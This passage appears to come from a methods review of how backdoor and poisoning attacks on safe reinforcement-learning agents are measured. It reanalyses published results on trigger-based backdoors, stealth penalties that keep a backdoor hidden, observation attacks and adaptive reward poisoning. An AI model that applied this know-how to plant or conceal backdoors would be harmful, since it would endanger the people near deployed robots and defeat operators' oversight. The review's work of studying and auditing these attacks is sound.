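A lung cancer trial described by Clark and colleagues shows how a rate can hide a difference in timing. Relapses occurred in 81.4% of patients who received only radiotherapy and 69.2% of those who also received chemotherapy. Clark and colleagues call these percentages potentially misleading because they don't reflect how long patients stayed in remission. The median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments, a much larger difference than the percentages suggest.

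The violation rate also rises with the horizon, since a longer episode gives the agent more chances to fail. In the constant-hazard example with p = 0.001, the rate is 39% over 500 steps and 63% over 1,000. A paper that reports only "39%" omits the horizon readers need to interpret it.

Publishing the survival curve would let readers look up the violation rate at any shorter horizon, if the agent behaves the same at the start of a long episode as in a short one. Zhao (2026) calls this the prefix assumption in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and finds that it can fail. In four experiments with two language models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. A robot policy that observes neither the episode's length nor the time remaining should not have this problem.

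The violation rate hardly distinguishes between attacks when it is near 100%, as with the two driving manoeuvres that both caused violations in every easy task. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which studies attempts to make language model agents assist with harmful requests, addresses the same problem with a measure, based on the restricted mean, of how many strategies an attacker has to try before one works. This measure distinguishes between systems whose final attack success rates are similar.

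Running many copies of a policy quickly brings the violation rate close to 100%. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that if M copies act independently, the chance that none has failed by step t is S(t) raised to the power M. With a hazard rate of 0.001 per step, a single robot would take 693 steps to reach a 50% chance of a violation, which is longer than the whole episode. If 100 robots receive the trigger together, the chance that at least one commits a violation passes 50% after 7 steps. A violation somewhere in the fleet is almost certain within 500 steps, so time to failure is more useful to the fleet's owner than the violation rate.

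### What time to failure leaves out

Mean time to failure, when calculated only over episodes that fail, does not show how rare failures are. An attack that works in one episode out of a thousand, at step 5, has a time to failure of 5 steps. *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting patient survival with neural networks, similarly warns that discarding censored cases, where the event was not observed, can bias a model.

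The mean also doesn't show how early some failures happen. If half of the violations come at step 10 and half at step 390, the conditional mean is 200, the same as for attack B. An operator who needs 50 steps to react could prevent every violation in attack B but only half of these violations. Clark and colleagues say that survival times are usually so skewed that researchers seldom use the mean and instead report the median.

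The median doesn't exist within the horizon unless at least half of the episodes contain a violation, so attack A has no median by this definition. A lower percentile, such as the step by which 10% of all episodes have had a violation, exists for more attacks and reflects both how many episodes have a violation and how early it occurs. The 10% step is 20 for attack A and 200 for attack B.

### How precise the numbers are

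The conditional mean uses only the episodes that failed, so it is often less precise than one would expect from the number of test episodes. With 100 episodes of each attack, the violation rates for hazard rates of 0.001 and 0.002 should differ by 24 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, which is usually enough to tell the attacks apart. The conditional means should differ by 20 steps, but with a standard error of about 29. Even 1,000 episodes of each attack would only reduce that error to about 9 steps.

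Royston and Parmar give the standard error of the restricted mean as the standard deviation of the restricted times divided by the square root of the sample size, if no episode is censored before the horizon. The 36-step difference between attacks A and B has a standard error of about 26 steps with 100 episodes per attack and 8 with 1,000, so a small test could easily rank the two attacks incorrectly by restricted mean.

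Two policies trained with the same attack can behave differently because they started from different random network weights and had different experiences. Running more episodes with one policy gives a better estimate of how dangerous that policy is, but doesn't show whether the attack would work again on a newly trained one. Suppose five separately trained policies have violation rates of 10%, 20%, 60%, 90% and 95%, each measured over 200 episodes. The mean is 55%, with a standard error of 1.6 points if all 1,000 episodes are treated as independent, but about 17 points if it is calculated from the five policies' rates.

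A few training runs can look consistent by chance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a standard algorithm that did very badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have about a 60% chance of including no bad ones. If a poisoning attack failed to plant its backdoor in 5% of runs, most ten-run studies would record no failures.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) expresses this uncertainty as an interval. All 50 of its training runs showed a certain behaviour, and it gave a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that a new run would show it too. For three successes in three runs, the same method gives a lower limit of only 44%.

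Researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues measured how far a 95% interval extended on either side of the average score. This distance fell from about 90% of the average with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and they chose to use ten. On two tasks, however, three runs happened to give similar scores, and the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning benchmarks, found that a common type of confidence interval needs at least 100 runs per task to be reliable.

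Pooling episodes from different policies can also distort the shape of the survival curve. Suppose an attack succeeds in half of the policies, which then have a constant hazard rate of 2% per step, and has little effect in the rest, which have a constant rate of 0.02%. The pooled hazard rate starts at about 1%. After 200 steps it is about 0.06%, because nearly all the episodes still running come from the second group. A robot with a working backdoor is still as likely to fail on the next step as it was on the first, but an operator who sees only the pooled curve might conclude that any robot is fairly safe once it has survived 200 steps with the trigger on.

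Zhao describes the same effect in AI agents that carry out long tasks. Ord had suggested that such agents have a constant hazard rate, but concluded in 2026 that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant rate, can produce the same curve. Under some assumptions, repeating the same task several times can help distinguish the two explanations. For poisoned policies, the equivalent is to test each policy many times and record which policy produced each episode.

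### When the rule is a cost budget

Many safe reinforcement learning studies report only whether the average cost stays within a budget, not the violation rate or the time to failure. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25.

Guo and colleagues also used a budget of 25 when they tested PNAct. They trained policies to imitate a safe policy normally, but to imitate one that ignores costs when they saw the trigger, five vases in a particular arrangement. In the test tasks, a simulated robot (a car, a point robot or a four-legged "ant") headed for a goal among eight hazards.

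They count a backdoor as effective if the trigger pushes the average cost above both the budget and its normal level, and as stealthy if the trigger does not lower the reward and the cost without the trigger stays within the budget. They tested 45 combinations of robot, safe training algorithm and trigger frequency, with 100 episodes per condition. Of these combinations, 41 were effective, 43 were stealthy and 40 were both. The table shows a selection. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO are the algorithms that produced the safe policies, and the number n after each means that about one training episode in n contained the trigger.

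| Robot and training | Cost without trigger | Cost with trigger | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, TRPO-Lag, 5 | 22.9 ± 20.0 | 55.2 ± 32.3 | Yes |
| Car, RCPO, 15 | 18.8 ± 25.0 | 49.4 ± 45.3 | Yes |
| Ant, PPO-Lag, 15 | 19.8 ± 100.2 | 49.7 ± 123.2 | Yes |
| Point, PPO-Lag, 20 | 24.99 ± 28.2 | 25.78 ± 31.3 | Yes |
| Ant, RCPO, 20 | 20.6 ± 20.0 | 22.1 ± 24.1 | No |

The top two rows are convincing because the cost more than doubles. The fourth row passes both tests, but by less than one unit of cost on each side of the budget. Guo and colleagues call the figures after the ± sign variances, though they look like standard deviations. Either way, the 0.79 difference could easily be due to chance.

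The effectiveness test also needs a comparison with standard policies. Guo and colleagues measured nine of these, one for each robot and safe algorithm, in the same vase arrangement. Two of them would count as "effective" backdoors even though nobody had poisoned them. The point robot trained with TRPO-Lag, for example, had a cost of 28.2 normally and 31.4 with the vases in the trigger positions. Both would fail the stealth test because they exceed the budget without the trigger. Four of the nine standard policies exceed the budget without the trigger, compared with one of the 45 poisoned ones, so an owner who chose between policies by their normal cost could well pick a poisoned one.

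An average cost can be a poor guide to the violation rate, as it is for the ant with a normal cost of 19.8 ± 100.2. Costs can't be negative, so a few episodes must have had very high costs. The mean and spread would be the same if about 4% of episodes had a cost of 526 each and the rest had none. The violation rate would then be only 4%.

A strict enough budget for unsafe states limits the violation rate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives unsafe states a cost slightly below 1 and safe states a small negative cost, chosen so that an episode's total cost equals its number of unsafe states minus δ. If the average total is at most zero, the average number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so is the share of episodes with any unsafe state, since that share can't exceed the average. But a low violation rate doesn't guarantee a low average. A robot that spends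 50 steps in a hazard in 1% of episodes has a violation rate of 1% but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, the limit on the violation rate is 25, which isn't useful because the rate can't exceed 1.

Timing a budget violation requires a budget that applies to each episode, since an average over many episodes is not exceeded at any particular step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a rule of this kind, which requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a looser version that allows a small probability of going over. If C_t is the total cost after t steps and B is the budget, the first violation is

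$$\tau_B = \min\{t : C_t > B\}$$

If costs are never negative, the survival function becomes P(C_t ≤ B), and everything above about hazard rates and means still applies. The looser rule is then a limit on the violation rate.

Changing the rule for what counts as a violation can reverse which of two attacks causes failure first. Suppose one attack makes the robot briefly enter a hazard at step 30 and behave normally afterwards, and another makes it enter a hazard at step 200 and stay there. If any unsafe step is a violation, the times to failure are 30 and 200. If a violation instead means exceeding a cost budget of 25, with each unsafe step costing 1, the first attack never causes a violation and the second causes one at step 225. In some of the tasks built by Tomilin and colleagues, the cost also grows with how far the robot goes into a hazard. A robot that stays just inside the edge, at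 a cost of 0.1 per step, could do so for 250 steps without exceeding the budget.

PNAct's published averages don't show when either kind of violation happens. Its triggered policy imitates one that ignores hazards, so the robot probably enters hazards when they lie on its route to the goal. It could therefore accumulate a high cost even if its first violation comes late. Recording the cost at every step would show when each kind of violation happens in the same episodes.

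Whether to measure the time to the first violation or the time until accumulated harm exceeds a budget depends on the kind of harm. A budget suits harm that builds up, such as battery use in an electric car that has to reach a charging station. The first violation matters more for a robot working near people, because its first collision may already cause the injury the safety rule was meant to prevent.

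## How attacker strength changes the time to failure

An attacker is stronger if they can tamper with more training steps, control the agent's actions as well as its data, learn more about the system, or decide when the trigger appears. In their 2024 backdoor experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied the budget, the control of actions and the type of trigger, and reported a time to failure for every combination. No other published experiment covers the question in as much detail.

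### The experiment

Besides Goal, Push and Circle, the robot learned a fourth task, Button, in which it must touch the correct button while avoiding hazards and the wrong button. Jiang and colleagues trained every policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested poisoning ratios of 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 (50,000 to 200,000 steps) and chose the poisoned steps at random.

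The study compared six attacks at each ratio. Four were strong and weak versions of the study's own active and passive backdoors. The other two were strong and weak versions of TrojDRL, adapted to use the same false sensor reading as the active backdoor. The strong TrojDRL version forces a malicious action and rewards it with +1. The weak version gives a higher reward the closer the robot's own action comes to the malicious one, because a robot with continuous controls would almost never match it exactly.

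The table shows the results for the smallest and largest ratios. Each cell gives the violation rate over 1,000 test episodes, followed by the time to failure in steps.

| Task, ε | Strong passive | Weak passive | Strong active | Weak active | Strong TrojDRL | Weak TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 0.005 | 28.9%, 72 | 24.8%, 80 | 12.1%, 156 | 8.4%, 120 | 10.8%, 209 | 14.1%, 192 |
| Goal, 0.02 | 51.4%, 63 | 41.2%, 72 | 60.0%, 79 | 50.6%, 74 | 35.6%, 52 | 33.0%, 134 |
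| Circle, 0.005 | 16.6%, 415 | 12.8%, 419 | 15.9%, 425 | 14.4%, 438 | 5.4%, 480 | 2.2%, 478 |
| Circle, 0.02 | 36.8%, 336 | 28.8%, 418 | 49.6%, 392 | 40.8%, 353 | 9.6%, 448 | 10.8%, 452 |
| Push, 0.005 | 85.6%, 234 | 48.4%, 559 | 64.3%, 473 | 38.2%, 718 | 37.4%, 727 | 20.2%, 895 |
| Push, 0.02 | 99.4%, 90 | 83.2%, 337 | 97.8%, 124 | 48.4%, 585 | 92.1%, 319 | 47.4%, 639 |
| Button, 0.005 | 48.2%, 180 | 33.8%, 194 | 47.0%, 165 | 33.6%, 181 | 23.0%, 190 | 15.8%, 192 |
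| Button, 0.02 | 90.4%, 81 | 89.2%, 92 | 90.2%, 82 | 77.2%, 136 | 57.2%, 158 | 46.8%, 166 |

### What a larger budget does

Quadrupling the number of poisoned steps raised the violation rate and shortened the time to failure for all six attacks in all four tasks, but the effect on time varied widely. The strong passive attack in Push became 62% faster, while the weak passive attack in Circle was less than two steps faster, even though its violation rate more than doubled.

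Smaller increases in the budget strengthened attacks less reliably. Of the 72 increases from one ratio to the next, 15 raised the time to failure and 8 lowered the violation rate. In Goal, for example, raising ε from 0.015 to 0.02 increased the strong active attack's violation rate from 48.6% to 60.0%, but its time to failure also rose, from 51 steps to 79. Chance could explain that rise, since the spread at the higher ratio was 25 steps. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the weak passive attack in Circle, where the time to failure rose from 419 steps to 461 between the two lowest ratios, with a spread of less than 10 steps at each.

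A larger poisoning budget could plausibly increase the average time to failure. Suppose a small budget produces a backdoor that works only when the robot starts near a hazard. A larger budget might make it work from farther away too, and these additional failures would take longer because the robot has more distance to cover. Both the violation rate and the mean time to failure among the episodes that fail would then rise.

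### What the reported times average

Although Jiang and colleagues don't state how they counted episodes without a violation, the numbers for Push suggest a rule.

If a safe episode counts as 1,000 steps, the safe episodes alone put a lower limit on the average. For the strong passive attack at ε = 0.005, 14.4% of episodes were safe, so they contribute 144 steps. The other 90 steps of the reported 234 must come from the 85.6% of episodes that failed, which would make their mean about 105 steps:

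$$0.144 \times 1000 + 0.856 \times 105 \approx 234$$

All 24 results for Push pass this test, with each reported time exceeding the safe episodes' contribution by between 33 and 240 steps. This would be very unlikely if the times were averages over failed episodes only, so they look like restricted means.

The horizon of 1,000 is also an inference, because the paper uses T without giving it a value. The longest average time in the Push results is 895 steps, so the horizon must be at least that long. The weak TrojDRL attack at ε = 0.015 had 73.4% safe episodes and an average time of 767 steps, so a safe episode can't count for more than about 1,044 steps. A horizon of 1,000 fits between these limits and is a common choice. *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000-step episodes for similar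 navigation tasks.

With this rule, the Push times can be split into two parts.

| Attack in Push | Violation rate | Reported time | Part from safe episodes | Implied mean of failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong passive, 0.005 | 85.6% | 234 | 144 | 105 |
| Strong passive, 0.015 | 92.6% | 144 | 74 | 76 |
| Strong passive, 0.02 | 99.4% | 90 | 6 | 85 |
| Weak passive, 0.005 | 48.4% | 559 | 516 | 89 |
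| Weak passive, 0.02 | 83.2% | 337 | 168 | 204 |
| Strong TrojDRL, 0.02 | 92.1% | 319 | 79 | 260 |

The strong passive attack appears to become much faster as ε rises, with its time falling by 144 steps. But 138 of those steps come from having fewer safe episodes. The weak passive attack also looks faster at the higher ratio, although its failures may actually have come later. (The 89 in its row is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the violation rate changes the safe part by 10 steps, and the published spread for that rate is 6.1 points.)

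Time to failure can distinguish between attacks even when their violation rates are high and nearly equal. The strong passive attack at ε = 0.015 and the strong TrojDRL attack at ε = 0.02 have almost the same violation rate, 92.6% and 92.1%, but their times to failure are 144 and 319 steps. Safe episodes explain only 5 steps of that gap. The rest is because failures took roughly three times as long to occur under TrojDRL, which would give an operator more time to stop the agent.

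The Goal times can't follow the same rule. At ε = 0.005, 71.1% of episodes under the strong passive attack were safe, so counting each as 1,000 steps would put the average above 711, but the reported time is 72. A shorter horizon doesn't explain the difference. The strong active attack has a time of 156 steps in Goal, so the horizon must be at least that long. The strong TrojDRL attack at ε = 0.02 had 64.4% safe episodes and would then average at least 100 steps, but its reported time is 52.

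The Goal times may cover only failed episodes, or they may count every episode for as long as it lasted. In a later study, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) ended each episode as soon as the robot reached its goal or broke the safety rule. If they did the same in 2024, a safe Goal episode could end in well under 100 steps, while a robot that never pushed its box to the goal would run until the horizon. This rule would then explain the times in both tasks. The Goal figures would be average episode lengths, which fall when the robot either crashes or reaches the goal sooner.

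The times for Circle are nearly consistent with a restricted mean with a horizon of 500 steps. All 24 are below 500, and 18 exceed what the safe episodes alone would contribute to that mean. The other six fall short by up to 37 steps. Whatever the exact rules were, times from different tasks are not comparable.

### Were the attacks designed for speed?

Jiang and colleagues noticed that a higher violation rate usually, but not always, went with a shorter time to violation. They suggest the exceptions arise because they did not design their attacks to cause violations quickly.

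The agreement between the two measures depends on the task. A rank correlation of −1 would mean a higher violation rate always came with a shorter time. Across the 24 results for each task, the correlation is −0.99 in Push, −0.91 in Button, −0.65 in Circle and −0.58 in Goal. If the times are restricted means, a higher violation rate automatically lowers the average, so the near-perfect correlation in Push would be weak evidence about speed.

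The way the attackers poisoned the rewards only partly supports the explanation. They paid the robot a bonus of 50 for breaking the safety rule, and the learning algorithm multiplied future rewards by 0.99 for every step of delay. A violation 10 steps away was therefore worth

$$50 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 45$$

and one 100 steps away only about 18. Nobody set out to make the attack fast, but the robot had a clear incentive to hurry.

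The attackers also gave the robot a penalty of 50 for entering the trigger zone, to stop the passive backdoor from sending it toward hazards from far away. This penalty is a weaker deterrent when the crash comes quickly. Ignoring smaller rewards along the way, a robot that enters and crashes 10 steps later loses about 5 overall, while one that takes 100 steps loses about 32. Because the deterrent is supposed to keep the backdoor hidden, speed and stealth partly conflict for this type of backdoor. Jiang and colleagues' proof of stealth accordingly requires the number of steps before the violation to be "sufficiently large".

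The TrojDRL versions reward the malicious action itself, wherever the robot is, and give no bonus for reaching a hazard, so one would expect them to be slower. They are slower in Push and Button, where the strong TrojDRL attack took 319 and 158 steps at ε = 0.02, compared with 124 and 82 for the strong active attack. In Goal, however, the strong TrojDRL attack had the shortest time of all six attacks, 52 steps, despite a violation rate of only 35.6%. The strong active attack took 79 steps there, with a violation rate of 60.0%.

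This is the most striking reversal in the data, but it is hard to interpret. The spreads are 17 and 25 steps, and the paper doesn't give the number of repeated runs, so the gap could be noise. If the Goal times include safe episodes at their actual length, the 52 steps might also partly reflect robots that reached the goal quickly. Not being designed for speed doesn't explain the reversal, since the TrojDRL attack was designed for speed even less.

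### Errors in the published numbers

Jiang and colleagues name the wrong attack in their example of the disagreement. They write that the strong passive attack reached a violation rate of 60.0% at ε = 0.02, while the weak active attack had a lower rate and a shorter time. In their table, the 60.0% belongs to the strong active attack in Goal. The strong passive attack reached 51.4%, and its time of 63 steps was shorter than the weak active attack's 74, so the example works only if "passive" is changed to "active". The journal version repeats the mistake. Even the corrected example is weak evidence, because the two times differ by only 5 steps (79 for the strong active attack and 74 for the weak one) and one of the spreads is 25.

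A more serious problem affects the TrojDRL times for Goal and Button at the two lowest ratios:

| Attack, ε | Goal | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Strong TrojDRL, 0.005 | 209.1 ± 20.9 | 190.1 ± 19.7 |
| Strong TrojDRL, 0.01 | 190.1 ± 19.7 | 209.1 ± 20.9 |
| Weak TrojDRL, 0.005 | 191.7 ± 14.6 | 191.6 ± 14.6 |
| Weak TrojDRL, 0.01 | 186.5 ± 10.4 | 186.5 ± 10.4 |

The two strong results are the same pair of numbers in reverse order, and the weak results are identical except for a difference of 0.1. Independent measurements of two different tasks would not match this closely in both mean and spread four times. The violation rates in the same cells do differ between the tasks.

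The numbers probably belong to Button. The later Button times continue smoothly from them (186 and 158 for the strong attack), whereas in Goal the strong attack's time drops from 190 to 73 and the weak attack's from 187 to 69. If so, the true Goal times are missing, and we lose the evidence that Jiang and colleagues' attacks are faster than TrojDRL in Goal at small budgets. Leaving out the four doubtful Goal results also weakens the correlation between violation rate and time in Goal, from −0.58 to −0.35.

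The paper's claim that all four of its attacks outperform the baselines is also too strong. In Goal at ε = 0.005, the weak active attack had a violation rate of 8.4%, lower than the weak TrojDRL attack's 14.1%.

### Control of actions, knowledge and the trigger

Controlling the agent's actions helped attackers more consistently than anything else. In all 32 pairs of strong and weak versions of Jiang and colleagues' own attacks, the strong version had the higher violation rate. It was also faster in 26 of them. The six exceptions are all in Goal and Circle, the two tasks where time and violation rate agree least.

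The strong attacks' advantage was largest in Push. With 50,000 poisoned steps, the strong passive attack did better on both measures than the weak one did with 200,000, and the same was true of the active attacks. In this task, then, controlling the actions helped the attacker more than quadrupling the number of poisoned steps. In the other three tasks, however, the weak attacks with 200,000 poisoned steps had higher violation rates than the strong ones with 50,000.

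Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the strong attacker always showing the robot the best malicious action. But choosing that action requires knowledge of the system and its surroundings, which the weak attacker doesn't need. The two attackers therefore differ in both their control over the actions and their knowledge. An attacker who controlled the actions but chose them badly might do no better than a weak one, but nobody tested that case.

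The third difference is that only an active attacker controls the trigger. At the smallest budget, the strong passive attack had a higher violation rate than the strong active one in all four tasks, though the gap was large only in Goal and Push. This may be because every poisoned step of a passive attack takes place beside a hazard, where it teaches the robot something useful to the attacker. At the largest budget, the active attack had the higher rate in Goal and Circle, and the two rates were almost equal in the other tasks.

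Jiang and colleagues consider passive backdoors more harmful because they leave less time to react. Their strong passive attack had a shorter time to failure than the strong active one in 12 of 16 comparisons. However, their claim is about the time after the trigger, and the passive times were probably measured from the start of the episode, so the comparison can't be used to test it.

Some of the violations under attack may be ordinary accidents. The standard policy's violation rate is missing, but a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues provides a rough substitute. They trained a robot with PPO for 10 million steps on a Goal task with three hazards, and it violated the safety rule in less than 2% of episodes. If the 2024 setup was similar, ordinary accidents explain few of the violations under attack, and poisoning probably caused most of the 13.0% violation rate in Goal under the strong active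 attack when its trigger was absent.

The victim's learning algorithm matters too, although the evidence covers only violation rates. In Push, the strong passive attack reached a violation rate of 76.2% against TD3 and 54.8% against SAC, two algorithms that reuse old experience during training. Jiang and colleagues don't state the poisoning ratio for these tests, but the attack was less effective than against PPO, where even the smallest ratio gave 85.6%.

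### Attacks on a finished policy

An attacker can also falsify what a trained policy observes, without tampering with training. The attacker's budget is then the largest change allowed to a sensor reading, rather than a share of training steps. Three studies from 2026 examine such attacks on agents with safety constraints.

Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of the attacker's budget from that of its knowledge, which their backdoor experiment had not done. The attacker always knew the safety rule, and could also know the policy, the dynamics (how the robot's state responds to its actions), both or neither. An attacker who didn't know the policy trained a substitute and used it to work out the false readings. The table shows the violation rates in Goal over 500 episodes.

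| Largest change to a reading | Knows both | Policy only | Dynamics only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 14.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.0% | 34.2% | 30.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.15 | 74.6% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 38.6% |

The attacker's knowledge made almost no difference with the smallest budget but nearly doubled the violation rate with the largest. An attacker who knows which action would cause a crash can't exploit that if the permitted change is too small to make the policy choose it. The attacker's goal also mattered. Three existing attacks that try to lower the agent's reward or disrupt its actions reached a violation rate of at most 11.4% in the same task, well below that of the least informed attacker who targeted safety.

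The study does not report time to violation. It gives violation rates, average distances from the unsafe regions, and the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal. The horizon in Goal was 10,000 steps, so times to violation could vary widely. Each episode stopped at its first violation, so the length of a failed episode is its time to violation.

Fan and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the safety rule and has to infer it from recordings of the agent. To save effort, the attacker interferes only at vulnerable moments, when the safety margin is in the lowest tenth of its last 20 values. They measure efficiency as cost per unit of perturbation:

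$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{average safety cost per episode}}{\text{largest permitted change}}$$

This measure has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't subtract the cost the agent incurs without an attack, which was 9.19 per episode in their Goal task. An attack that did nothing would score 46 with a permitted change of 0.20 and 919 with one of 0.01, so reducing the permitted change would make it seem more efficient. Second, the measure ignores how many steps the attacker disturbed, although interfering less often is one of the method's main claimed advantages.

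The published efficiencies don't match the formula either. Fan and colleagues report an average cost above 60 in Goal for the best-informed attacker with a permitted change of 0.20, which should give an efficiency above 300, but their table lists 0.23. The table's proportions are still informative if all its values use the same scale. Efficiency rose from 0.08 to 0.23 when the permitted change doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, so the cost must have increased almost sixfold. For an attacker without knowledge of the policy or the dynamics, efficiency fell from 0.02 to 0.01, so doubling the permitted change produced essentially no increase in cost.

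In one of their two test procedures, Fan and colleagues stopped each episode at the first violation. They report how often that happened but not when, so the safest conclusion is about the rate. In Goal, the strongest attack cut the share of safe episodes from 41% to 10%.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of agents in which an attacker can falsify some members' observations. The number of compromised agents is therefore another kind of attack budget. They proved an upper limit on how much an attack on a single step can raise the expected safety cost. This limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but only linearly with the size of the perturbation.

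An upper limit doesn't predict what a real attack will achieve, and the measured costs grew more slowly than the square of the number of compromised agents. In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, the attack raised the average cost for one training method from 0 to 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. For another method, the cost rose from 66.1 without an attack to 106.5, 126.4 and 129.8, so the third agent added little. Increasing the size of the perturbation was a less reliable way to cause harm. With two or three compromised agents, the attack was strongest at a perturbation of about 0.06, and larger perturbations did not always help.

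Zhu and colleagues measured total cost per episode, which doesn't show when the harm began. They did derive a limit for an attack that lasts only K steps, which is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an attack of 10 steps has about 10% of the limit for an unending attack, and one of 100 steps has about 63%. This relates harm to the attack's duration, but the levelling-off comes from the discounting of later costs. It would look the same for a team that fails on the first step and for one that fails on the fiftieth.

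## How much training an attack needs

Time to failure is measured from when the poisoned agent is put into use. Before that, the attacker has to get the unwanted behaviour into the policy, which usually takes training. A second measure is how much training it takes before the policy first meets the attacker's criterion, for example choosing the target action in 95% of triggered observations.

Measuring how much training an attack needs raises some of the same difficulties as measuring time to failure. Researchers test the policy only at intervals, so they can't measure when the attack succeeds more precisely than the gap between tests. The policy also keeps changing during training, so it may meet the criterion at one test and miss it at the next. If the attack hasn't succeeded when training ends, its time is censored, like that of an episode without a violation.

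### Three ways to count

An attack's effort can be measured by the number of training steps, the number of poisoned steps, or the total reward change, which adds up how far the attacker moved each reward from its true value. These measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose a dense attack changes the reward by 1 on one step in 10, while a sparse attack changes it by 20 on one step in 1,000. If the sparse attack needs 10 times as many training steps to succeed, it poisons a tenth as many steps as the dense attack but makes twice the total reward change.

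| | Dense attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps until success | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Poisoned steps | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Total reward change | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The dense attack succeeds 20 times sooner and changes the rewards by a quarter as much in total, but it poisons five times as many steps. Time to success matters most if the attacker will soon lose access to the training system, while the number of poisoned steps matters most if each one risks discovery.

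The poisoning ratio depends on how long the victim trains the agent as well as on the attack. TrojDRL's 20,000 poisoned steps would have given twice the ratio in a training run half as long.

An attack can succeed even when the total reward change is zero. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes "reward-free" backdoors, which the attacker plants by altering how the simulated world behaves.

### How large the reward changes must be

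Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an attacker can succeed by changing only the rewards, by at most Δ per step. The attacker wants the victim to learn a particular policy and doesn't use a trigger. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state, meaning the reward the action earns plus the discounted rewards that follow. The victim usually picks the action with the highest value, but in the experiments it acted at random 10% of the time.

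The main example is a chain of five states. The learner starts in state 4, next to the goal in state 5, and can move left or right. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is to always move right. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except in state 1, at the far left, where it should move left and bump into the wall.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, moving right from state 1 is worth 0.3851. Bumping into the wall first and then heading for the goal is worth 0.2466. The attacker has to overcome this difference of 0.1385.

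A small enough limit on the reward changes makes this impossible. Changing every reward by Δ changes an action's value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which adds up to Δ/(1−γ). At best, the attacker lowers the value of the right action by this amount and raises that of the wrong one by the same amount. The attack therefore fails in the long run if

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times \text{gap} = 0.05 \times 0.1385 \approx 0.0069$$

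For the upper threshold, Zhang and colleagues constructed an attack that works. It raises the values of the target actions by Δ/(1+γ) and lowers those of the alternatives by the same amount. They proved that the rewards that produce these values never differ from the true ones by more than Δ. The attack reverses the learner's preference if

$$\Delta > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\times \text{gap} = 0.95 \times 0.1385 \approx 0.132$$

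(If the target policy differs from the best one in several states, the largest gap counts.)

The theory doesn't determine what happens between the two thresholds. The upper one is 19 times the lower one here, and would be 199 times as large with γ = 0.99. In the chain experiments, attacks still worked with a limit of 0.1, so an attacker doesn't always need to reach the upper threshold.

Below the lower threshold, the attacker can't keep the target policy in place forever, but the learner might still adopt it briefly while its estimates are poor. Measuring only the time to first success could therefore make an attack that is bound to fail look successful. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every step at which the learner's table disagrees with the target policy, including steps after the learner first adopts it.

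### Why it helps to watch the learner

A non-adaptive attack fixes its reward changes in advance for each state and action. An adaptive attack also uses the learner's current estimates, which can make the attack much faster.

In the chain, a learner under a non-adaptive attack soon moves right in states 2 to 4, as the attacker wants. It then hardly ever reaches state 1, where it still hasn't learned the action the attacker wants, because it moves left only when it explores and picks left, which is 5% of the time, and it usually moves right again on the next step. The table shows the average number of steps this learner takes to get from the start to the far left, calculated from the equations of Zhang and colleagues.

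| States in the chain | Steps to reach the far left |
|---|---|
| 4 | 420 |
| 5 | 8,040 |
| 6 | 152,840 |

Each extra state multiplies the wait by about 19. In the five-state experiment, the non-adaptive attack took 9,430 steps, so most of those steps were probably spent waiting for the learner to reach state 1 by chance.

The adaptive attack first leads the learner to state 1 by adjusting the rewards so that moving left looks better in whichever state the learner is in. Once the learner reaches state 1, the attack teaches it to bump into the wall, and only then teaches it to move right in the other states. If the attacker taught it to move right in state 2 first, that would cut off the route to state 1.

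Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of steps at which the learner disagrees with the target policy is at most

$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,T}{1-q} + \frac{|A|}{1-q}\left(\frac{|A|}{q}\right)^{k} D$$

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, k the number of states in which the attacker wants a particular action, T the horizon and q the share of random actions. D is the longest average time that the learner needs to get from one state to another by the best route. In simple grid worlds, D grows at most with the square of the number of states. The whole bound is then polynomial in |S|, provided that k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S| and T no faster than |S| itself.

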